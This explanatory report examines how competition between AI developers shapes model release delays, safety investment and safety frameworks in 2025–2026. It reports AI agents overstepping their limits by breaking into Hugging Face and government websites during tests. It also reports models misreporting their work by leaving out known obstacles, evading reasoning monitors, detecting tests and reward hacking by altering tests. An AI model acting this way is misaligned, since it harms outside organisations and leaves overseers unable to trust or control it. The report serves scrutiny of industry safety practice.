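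Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the company had been working on GPT-5.2 for many months. She said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for launching that week. But months of earlier work don't rule out a last-minute change of date. The reports that OpenAI changed the date and overruled staff make it likely that Gemini 3 affected the schedule.

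The reports don't establish that OpenAI cut safety tests. The employees reportedly wanted a better model, which could mean a more capable one rather than a safer one, and OpenAI published a system card on launch day. OpenAI also postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents under the code red, so competition delayed some products while speeding up another.

### Anthropic holds back Mythos

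Anthropic had Mythos, a much more capable type of model, by February 2026 but did not release a model of this type to the public until it launched Fable 5 in June. In the meantime, selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches article about the company's delays, quotes Amodei's estimate from October that waiting had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

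*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes what Anthropic lost by not releasing a model earlier as one of many times it gave up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Nobody can observe the sales it would have made with an earlier release, but its business grew quickly anyway. By April it had overtaken OpenAI among Ramp's customers, although most of them could buy only older Claude models, not its best one.

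Anthropic was also limiting how much its existing customers could use Claude in early 2026, so it might have struggled to supply a more demanding model to everyone. If so, waiting cost Anthropic less than Amodei's estimate, because it couldn't have made all of the lost sales even without the delay.

Anthropic had a lead of several months over its rivals, so it could delay releasing Fable 5 without falling behind. By June it had classifiers to block dangerous requests to the model, but according to Amodei its lead was also much smaller, which made further delay riskier. Either change could explain the timing of the release.

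### OpenAI slows Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 7 August, OpenAI announced it was slowing work on its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* calls this one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model over security.

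Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI To Slow Down Astra Model Release Over ‘Critical’ Cyber Capabilities* reports that OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter standards, encrypted the model's weights more heavily and restricted its connections to networks and tools. OpenAI also monitored the model's written reasoning whenever Astra worked as an agent. Government bodies and independent safety institutes were to test Astra before OpenAI gave wider access. On 18 August OpenAI also announced a pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for completing tasks.

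OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the same day, includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Any outside tester who started after the August announcement had less than four weeks to evaluate the model. That is longer than some had for o3 but far shorter than the six months for GPT-4, a much less capable model.

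Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI said later that day that Astra would follow soon. According to 第一财经, Altman admitted that OpenAI had finished training Astra some time before, but said it had slowed work on later models to leave enough time for safety. OpenAI could therefore have released Astra earlier. Fable 5.1 may have influenced the day of the announcement, but the four-week delay is stronger evidence that OpenAI was cautious than the shared date is that it rushed.

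Anthropic slowed down too, pausing training in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) around the time of its launch. Its models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety, thought that recent incidents had probably forced the pause. The incidents gave both companies a reason to stop at about the same time, so each risked losing less ground to the other by pausing.

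In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had also delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He suggested that the wider industry did not need to slow down. His account is weak evidence of what caused the delay. Meta could afford the delay more easily than most developers, since it does not depend on selling models.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

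OpenAI had planned to follow Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it was holding the model back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The company also wanted the model to give users a better account of its work.

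OpenAI delayed its model at a commercially awkward time. Its annual developer conference opened the next day, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Anthropic also launched Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI confirmed the delay.

OpenAI also had political reasons to be careful. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had, among other things, accessed government websites without permission. Its president, Greg Brockman, was due at the White House on 29 September for a meeting about AI companies' accountability. It would have been hard to defend there the release of a model that OpenAI's researchers thought might exceed its instructions.

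| 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| August | Slows Astra and pauses some training | Pauses some higher-risk training around the end of the month |
| 1–3 September | Releases GPT-6 Astra | Releases Fable 5.1 |
| 21–28 September | Pauses training again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Releases Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 |
| 7 October | Starts bringing GPT-6 to ChatGPT worldwide | Releases Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model |
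| 9–17 November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 30 November | | Announces that it has delayed its next training run |

OpenAI still had models to sell after it shelved the update to GPT-6 Astra. It went ahead with GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, and the existing Astra was less than four weeks old. Astra was also ahead of Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode, a coding test whose results Anthropic later published. Customers who wanted OpenAI's best model could keep using Astra, so the company mainly lost the extra business that an improved version would have attracted.

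### The replacement

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and retook the lead on that coding test. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release also came just before Anthropic's stock-market debut on 19 November. OpenAI advertised that its model beat the most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

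OpenAI can't have built and tested a model in eight days, and it had known since September that it needed a replacement, so Fable 5.2 or the listing could at most have affected the final choice of date. The sequence does look as though OpenAI could wait while it was ahead and stopped waiting once a rival had overtaken it, but Bloomberg describes no overruled employee or changed schedule like those from December 2025.

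OpenAI's own test results were mixed on whether seven extra weeks had solved the problems. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on launch day, and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1.

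Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, and it showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. Its resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) was lower at first, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests it would refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore be much better than GPT-6.1 at staying within its instructions and still be no better than GPT-6 Astra at reporting honestly.

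thezvi thinks that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because more capable models need to be better aligned. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reached the "High" level in its framework for AI self-improvement. The company strengthened its monitoring in response, so it did not simply ignore the added risk. But a product can pass a company's own bar either because the product has improved or because the company has come to accept more risk, and outsiders can't easily tell which happened.

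OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. On 18 November it published a document that listed its training pauses and the GPT-6.1 decision among its safety measures, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Five days later it began adding a version of GPT-6.2 Sol to ChatGPT for everyday conversation.

### A delay before training

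Anthropic's latest delay comes earlier, at pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights better against theft, and was not responding to an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

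Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Tech Trenches describes a narrower pause on some newer models until Anthropic has better classifiers to prevent misuse.

Tech Trenches doubts that the training delay means much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check when training begins. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on time, ten days before its shares began trading. The delay affected a model that customers weren't yet waiting for, not the products that would bring in money that quarter.

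But the delay probably did happen. Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had postponed pretraining a new model for more than a month. As Tech Trenches concedes, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. The legal risk is therefore better evidence that the delay happened than that legal risk caused it.

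Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic, whose shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning it announced the delay. But the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. The rise therefore doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, or show how they would react if a rival released a much better model in January.

### When a company can afford to wait

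In all of these cases, the company that waited had another source of revenue. Anthropic had older Claude models and a few customers for Mythos Preview, OpenAI had the first Astra, and Meta had advertising. Selling an older model brings in revenue that month and also keeps customers from setting up their work with a competitor, which matters more. Limited access does the same for a smaller group, which may include the customers willing to pay the most.

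A lead over rivals also makes it easier to delay a release, but it doesn't seem to be necessary. OpenAI slowed Astra in August although Anthropic was about to release a new model, and it shelved GPT-6.1 the same week Anthropic released two models. Both decisions followed serious incidents. A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's systems has more to lose from another accident, and its customers and regulators are watching more closely.

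Scandal doesn't always lead to restraint, however. xAI launched Grok 4 a day after its chatbot praised Hitler. The posts embarrassed xAI, while the break-ins in 2026 harmed other organisations and exposed the developers to their complaints. xAI also had far fewer business customers to reassure in 2025. Either difference could help explain why xAI went ahead.

The known delays were also short. OpenAI held Astra for about four weeks and replaced GPT-6.1 after seven weeks, and Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for roughly four months. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are usually a few months apart, and all of these delays fall within that gap. They are therefore weak evidence of whether a company would hold back a model for a year while its competitors moved ahead.

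Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think longer delays may be needed. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that the options under discussion included keeping future frontier models inside the companies and stopping the training of more advanced ones. Neither company has adopted such a policy for its next generation of models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* adds that some employees fear executives will put profits first. Anthropic replied that it may hold back releases even when this is costly, and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow launches.

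A developer gives up less by keeping a model inside the company than by not building it, because it can still use the model for research, including research on the next model. Customers lose access, but the company may lose little of its technical lead. Some of the danger also remains, since agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were only testing caused the break-ins. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make future models more capable, though it exempts work on safety and security. Customers faced a much longer delay with Mythos, but the 14-day wait applies to the kind of use that matters most in a race.

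## Where does the investment go, and how much reaches safety?

A developer that holds back a model still has to pay for the computers it has reserved. By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Much of this is due in later years, some as late as 2045, but $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would total about $68 billion in a year, which is less than the amount due in that period.

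### Paying before earning

Developers pay most of the cost of a new model before the first sale. Training takes weeks or months, and Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, warns that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed". Developers must also book computing capacity years ahead, before they know how much customers will use, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains.

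An example with invented numbers shows why this makes delay expensive. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and earns $400 million a month above its running costs. After six months a rival overtakes it, and its earnings halve until the developer replaces it at the end of the year. The model earns $3.6 billion, a profit of $600 million. If the developer had spent the first three of those months on further testing, the model would have earned $2.4 billion and lost $600 million. The loss would be smaller if customers kept paying for an older model during the testing, as many do. Raising prices to recover the lost earnings is difficult when open models with similar test scores cost far less.

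### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and raise

Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in all of 2025 and more than three times that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Of its $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026, $94.3 billion is an accounting charge, recorded because notes that convert into Anthropic shares became more valuable.

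The operating loss is a better guide to the pressure on the company. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, while computing and infrastructure costs rose from 48 to 58 per cent of revenue. If those costs had stayed at 48 per cent, they would have been about $1.7 billion lower and Anthropic would have made a profit.

OpenAI is losing far more. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing a Financial Times report, puts its latest quarterly operating loss at about $13.5 billion, including share-based pay. All the 2026 figures below are unaudited, because a prospectus needs an auditor's opinion only on full-year accounts and OpenAI has yet to publish a prospectus.

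| 2026, unaudited | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $33.2 billion in nine months | $35 billion forecast for the year |
| Operating loss, latest quarter | $567 million | about $13.5 billion |
| Fundraising | about $105 billion in November | $122 billion earlier in the year, and seeking up to $20 billion more |
| Stock-market listing | 19 November | postponed to the first half of 2027 |

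Anthropic sold its shares at $83. They closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By 1 December the company was worth about $1.4 trillion, slightly less than its $1.5 trillion value at listing. Its fundraising total includes a private sale of $26 billion in shares. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the buyers (The Korea Times, 2026, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*). Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Google, Microsoft and Amazon (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

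In September, OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and had not completed the round by 1 December. A company seeking that much money has a strong reason to show investors a new product. Yet OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, so the need for money doesn't always decide what it releases.

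### What each company buys with the money

Anthropic invests in what its paying customers use. *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (News, 2026) reports that its usage-based revenue rose by $24.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $6.5 billion for subscriptions. An agent that works on a customer's code for hours uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question, so Anthropic has a reason to invest in agents that can do longer tasks and in the computers to run them.

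Coding agents can also help build the next model. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic makes this the core of its business plan and claims it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. If he is right, the investment that sets Claude apart also speeds up the development that makes people worry about external safety.

OpenAI serves more people for free. It claims 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom nearly 100 million pay, so each paying user has to help cover the cost of about eleven free users unless advertisers cover it. OpenAI is also investing in robotics and its own chips, which it presents to investors as a long-term bet.

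Meta and xAI can already offer their assistants through their own social networks, and both are raising money for computing. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026), Meta hopes to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, has signed a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers.

Safety could attract some of this investment for the same reason. Azoulay and colleagues list safety and governance procedures among six "complementary assets", the things a company needs besides a good model to profit from it. The others include computing power and private data. They expect established companies to use their control of these assets to keep newcomers out.

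Jagadeesan and colleagues found the opposite, that an established company's strict safety standard helps a newcomer catch up. The two arguments differ over whether the newcomer needs safety procedures too. An established developer gains from having spent years building them if customers such as hospitals won't buy from a company without them, but if customers don't require them, they are only a cost that the newcomer avoids.

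### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

The best-known promise to invest in safety came from OpenAI. In July 2023 it set up a team to work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, led the team. OpenAI said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years.

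OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing capacity it had secured by July 2023, so the share would shrink as it bought more computers. If capacity grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2 per cent of the new total. The announcement also didn't say how much the researchers would get each year, so OpenAI could delay most of it until the end.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that it had never come close to receiving a fifth.

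That summer OpenAI told American senators that its 20 per cent commitment had always applied to safety work across the company. On that reading, software that filters abusive messages might count towards the commitment, as well as research on controlling superhuman AI. OpenAI has never published figures that show whether it kept the promise, on that reading or a narrower one.

A fifth of Anthropic's computing would have cost about $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than three times the company's operating loss. Even 1 per cent would have cost nearly $100 million. Computing power that researchers use for experiments is also unavailable for training the next model or answering customers, who often want more than the company can supply.

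### Who works on safety

Counts of safety staff are scarce and mostly unofficial. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in spring 2024, told Fortune that August that the company had once had about 30 people working on the long-term risks of highly capable AI and that only about 16 were left. His estimate left out people working on more immediate dangers.

In *Reflections on OpenAI*, published in July 2025, former engineer Calvin French-Owen wrote that many people at the company were building safety systems, with more focus on practical risks than theoretical ones. The practical risks included hate speech, self-harm, biological weapons and prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file take over a model. The theoretical ones included AI systems that seek power. His account and Kokotajlo's could both be accurate, since OpenAI could have many safety staff but few working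 on the problem that worried Kokotajlo.

Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. The month before, it had moved engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Better security makes it harder to steal a model and remove its safeguards, which protects outsiders as well as Anthropic's property. Customers were already asking for reliability and privacy. The move shows that Anthropic was willing to take people off other work, but it doesn't show how much of their time went to external safety.

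Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day Anthropic listed, Amodei said the company would have to direct even more of its talent to checking that its systems were safe and secure. Without a figure for how much of its talent already did this work, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether this happens.

Anthropic does have a commercial reason to keep its word, which is to retain staff. As Nolan notes, it warns in its prospectus that many employees joined for the safety mission and might leave if they thought the company was abandoning it. Researchers are hard to replace, so paying for work they believe in may be cheaper than losing them. This is one of the few market pressures that favour external safety even when buyers don't care about it.

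### Safety work that sells the product

Some safety work makes a model more useful. A coding agent may reward hack, meaning that it gets a high score without doing the task, for example by changing a test so that faulty code passes. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on what AI companies publish, mentions methods that reduce reward hacking as safety work that is good for business. A manager seeking funding for this work can point to customer complaints. Training a model to follow instructions and detecting stolen accounts are easy to justify in the same way.

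Research on whether a future model could hide dangerous abilities from its testers is much harder to fund, because no customer has asked for it.

Some user-facing safety work has the same difficulty. The New Republic quotes Anthropic's admission that the effects of regular use on mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour "are not yet fully understood". Studying these effects would take years and might show that people should use the product less.

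Investors are likely to favour the kind of safety work that helps sell products. Lucas Wyland Walter, co-founder of a tax software company, told Observer that Anthropic would have to show investors that safety was part of its business advantage and not a reason for slower growth. He argued that unreliable or unsafe results can be costly for customers. That is a good reason to fund reliability, but not external safety. thezvi thinks that in its prospectus Anthropic plays down its willingness to accept real costs for safety because it wants to look as normal as possible to investors.

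### Why people disagree about the boundary

Researchers sometimes disagree about whether work counts as safety. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Its inventors intended it to make AI do what people want. It also turned language models into chatbots that millions of people would use, which made the companies profitable enough to attract more investment and build more capable models. Whether it made the world safer depends on how one weighs the models' better behaviour against faster progress in their capabilities.

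There is a similar disagreement about whether today's commercial work prepares developers for more dangerous systems. If a future model goes wrong in much the same way as a coding agent that cheats on its tests, the methods that fix the agent may also help with the model. But if a more capable model learns to behave well only when it thinks someone is watching, those methods could make it only look safe. Results from the recent Claude models fit either view, since the models escaped from test environments less often but suspected more often that they were being tested.

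### Keeping safety research in-house

Published papers are a poor measure of how much a company invests in safety, because companies don't publish everything. French-Owen wrote that most of OpenAI's safety work stayed inside the company. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its work on existential risk was published. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance when his research drew attention to such risks. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. An Anthropic researcher quoted in *On closed-door AI safety research* said that staff were generally free to publish but had to consider whether a paper was worth the effort.

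Most of this probably has innocent explanations, as the essay acknowledges. Writing papers takes time, and publishing a way round a model's safeguards would help attackers. But product differentiation adds a commercial motive, because a developer that wins customers by being the safest loses some of that advantage when it tells rivals how to be equally safe. Similarly, in a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, people in the self-driving car industry described their companies' knowledge of crashes as a competitive advantage, which made them reluctant to share data.

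Demand for safer products may lead a company to invest more in safety, but it also gives that company a reason to withhold its results from competitors whose models could do just as much harm. This weakens the case for safety as a selling point, though the evidence that AI developers withhold research for this reason is still mostly anecdotal.

### What the accounts leave out

No frontier developer publishes its total spending on safety, the share of its computing power that safety research uses, or a full count of its safety staff by type of work. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which company spends the most on safety, or whether any of them spends a larger share than it did in 2023.

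A single percentage from each company wouldn't be enough to compare their spending on safety, because companies could calculate it differently. Suppose one developer spends 20 per cent of its research computing on safety and another spends 10 per cent of all its computing. If research accounts for 40 per cent of the first developer's computing, it spends only 8 per cent of all its computing on safety, less than the second. A developer could also raise its figure without doing anything new by reclassifying its spam filters as safety.

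A useful comparison of safety investment would count computing hours and full-time staff the same way at every company. It would separate the resources used to run safeguards on customers' requests from those used for research, and work that customers pay for from work that mainly protects people other than customers. Some projects would belong in both groups, so companies would have to list them separately and explain why. An outside auditor could check the totals without publishing the research.

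Anthropic's prospectus shows that a developer can report sensitive spending in detail when investors need it. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* describes how the table of contractual obligations was blank in the first public version, but an amendment a week later gave a total of $895.4 billion. The company also estimated another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments that the total left out. Investors need those numbers to judge whether Anthropic can pay its bills, but they can judge that without knowing how much it spends to protect people who aren't its customers.

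## Do safety commitments spread between rivals or give way?

Outsiders can read AI companies' safety promises but can't see how much the companies spend on safety. Anthropic argues that good promises spread through a "race to the top", in which a company that keeps a demanding promise and still succeeds puts pressure on its rivals to match it. Since 2023 most large developers have copied the practice of publishing a safety policy, but the promises that could stop a company from building or selling a model have proved much weaker.

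### The argument for setting an example

Amodei described in November 2026 how safety commitments spread between rivals. A leading developer adopts a responsible practice and shows that a company can follow it and still compete. Researchers, customers and journalists then start to expect the same from other developers. Those developers adopt the practice to avoid losing people, or lawmakers see that it works and require it of everyone.

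His main evidence comes from recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When a candidate accepts a job, he asks them to "tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". He says that once a few candidates have done so, other companies nearly always become much more interested in X. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this tactic but says candidates may mention X to fit in and please their new employer, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

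Pressure of this kind should work best for practices that cost little. Suppose publishing a safety policy takes $2 million of staff time, and a company without one loses five researchers who each cost $1 million to replace. Publishing would save the company money. But a two-month delay to a model that earns $400 million a month could cost it as much as $800 million. At that cost, the delay would break even only if it kept 800 researchers from leaving.

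In a race to the top, a company also loses its initial advantage as others catch up. If researchers prefer Anthropic because only Anthropic does X, they lose that reason when rivals copy X. Amodei asks recruits to advertise X to those rivals anyway, which suggests that he does want the rivals to follow.

He admits that the strategy involves a tension. A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards, but by staying ahead it also speeds up the whole field. thezvi objects that rivals then copy both the safety practices and the rush towards more powerful AI. He thinks the safety gains don't make up for the added speed, because even Anthropic's practices are far from good enough.

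### Twelve policies and what they contain

Safety frameworks are the best test of the argument. In these published policies, developers say which dangerous abilities they will look for in a model and what they will do if they find them. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. By August 2024 METR had three frameworks to compare, and by December 2025 there were twelve. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which elements each of the twelve contains.

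| Element of the framework | Companies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the policy | 12 |
| A process for changing the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
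| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Safety commitments that could stop a product are less common than those that describe how a company manages one. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have conditions for halting both release and development. xAI and Amazon have them only for release.

These counts record only whether an element is present, and the wording varies widely. Meta wrote that it would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk, while xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". All twelve companies can change their policies, so even a firm promise to stop lasts only until the company rewrites it. Publishing a framework therefore opens a company to some scrutiny but doesn't necessarily limit what it can do.

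It is also hard to know how much of the spread Anthropic caused. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Nine of the twelve frameworks appeared after METR's first comparison that August, so the Seoul promise alone could explain them. At least eight of the twenty companies had published no framework by December 2025. Dubach makes the general point in *Two Anthropics* that shared pressure from regulators can make rivals' policies look alike.

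According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's own review concluded that its policy had led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and that California and New York had then put the idea into law. CA23 (2026), a severe critic of the company, writes in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it can control, but has probably also improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

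Legislation gave safety frameworks more force than imitation among rivals did. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets them write it themselves. Anthropic wrote a separate document for this purpose, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which critics consider weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Promises that depend on rivals

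In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its framework that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer, a requirement OpenAI said was meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

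Anthropic and Google DeepMind had written similar clauses before OpenAI did. In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the measures in its framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Three leading developers had made their promises conditional within about six months, so escape clauses appeared at least as quickly as the frameworks had.

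Meta set its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. On a literal reading, a model that would have crossed a threshold might no longer cross it once a competitor had released one with the same abilities. For biological weapons, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used fixed baselines, which don't change when competitors release new models. OpenAI asked how much a model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compared it with a world without generative AI.

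### How one careless company can loosen the others

When developers' safety promises depend on what their rivals do, the least careful developer can lower the standard for everyone. Suppose four equally capable developers, A, B, C and D, have safeguards rated on a scale from 0 to 10. A is at 9, B at 8 and C at 6, and each has promised to stay there unless a rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards, in which case it need only stay one point above that rival. D has promised nothing and releases a model at 2. A, B and C can now all drop to 3 without breaking their promises.

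Each developer's decision to loosen its safeguards can look harmless on its own. Suppose D's model creates a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack in a given year. Because attackers can already use that model, the risk might rise only to 10.5 per cent if A loosens its safeguards, and B and C can make the same calculation about themselves. If the others had stayed strict, D might have cut the risk to 1 per cent by later improving its own safeguards. Once they have loosened theirs, attackers can respond to D's improvement by moving to another company's model, so no developer can bring the risk down alone.

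This reasoning applies only to misuse, where a strict company prevents little harm if an attacker can get the same help from a rival. A rival's carelessness doesn't make a company's own agents any safer. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were a separate danger from anything other companies had released, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would have added in full to the total danger.

How often a developer can use a clause that relaxes its safety commitments in response to a rival depends on how similar their models are. A leader several months ahead has no competitor with a comparable model, so its commitments hold without exception. When the leading models are close in ability, any of the companies can trigger everyone else's clause. Differences in tone or price don't prevent this, because the clauses refer to dangerous capabilities.

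### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy contained the best-known unconditional promise. The policy sorted models by AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the one below. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that the system required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

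Anthropic had earlier fallen short of a smaller promise, made in 2023, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without fully defining ASL-4. Anthropic replied that it had revised the system in October 2024 and that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the policy lacked the detailed tests for warning signs that Anthropic had originally promised. The main list of changes on its website did not mention their removal, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

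In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy removed the pledge to pause. Anthropic explained that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers would be unable to do safety research at the frontier. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

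Anthropic now promises to publish a plan for improving its safeguards, and reports every three to six months on the risks of its models. It also separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. In the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects to this division, arguing that if the industry-wide measures are what it would take to keep AI safe, a company that does less is by its own account not doing enough. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the old promise, but thinks that people had relied on that promise and that companies and governments will now find it harder to trust such commitments.

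Anthropic's explanation is hard to reconcile with the race to the top. If rivals follow a good example, a pause by a leading company should encourage others to pause, but Anthropic expected them to overtake the company that paused. Both beliefs can be right if rivals copy safety practices that are easy to adopt but take advantage when a company adopts more demanding ones. In that case, the race to the top works least well for the measures that would slow development most, which may be the ones that matter in an emergency.

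After dropping the pledge, Anthropic still put off its next training run in November, though no rule required it to. But it now decides each case as it arises, so outsiders can no longer point to a written condition and say that the company should have stopped.

### The September pledges

Anthropic tried again to set an example on 12 September 2026, when Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can learn far more from today's models than from those of 2023, when he saw little point in a pause.

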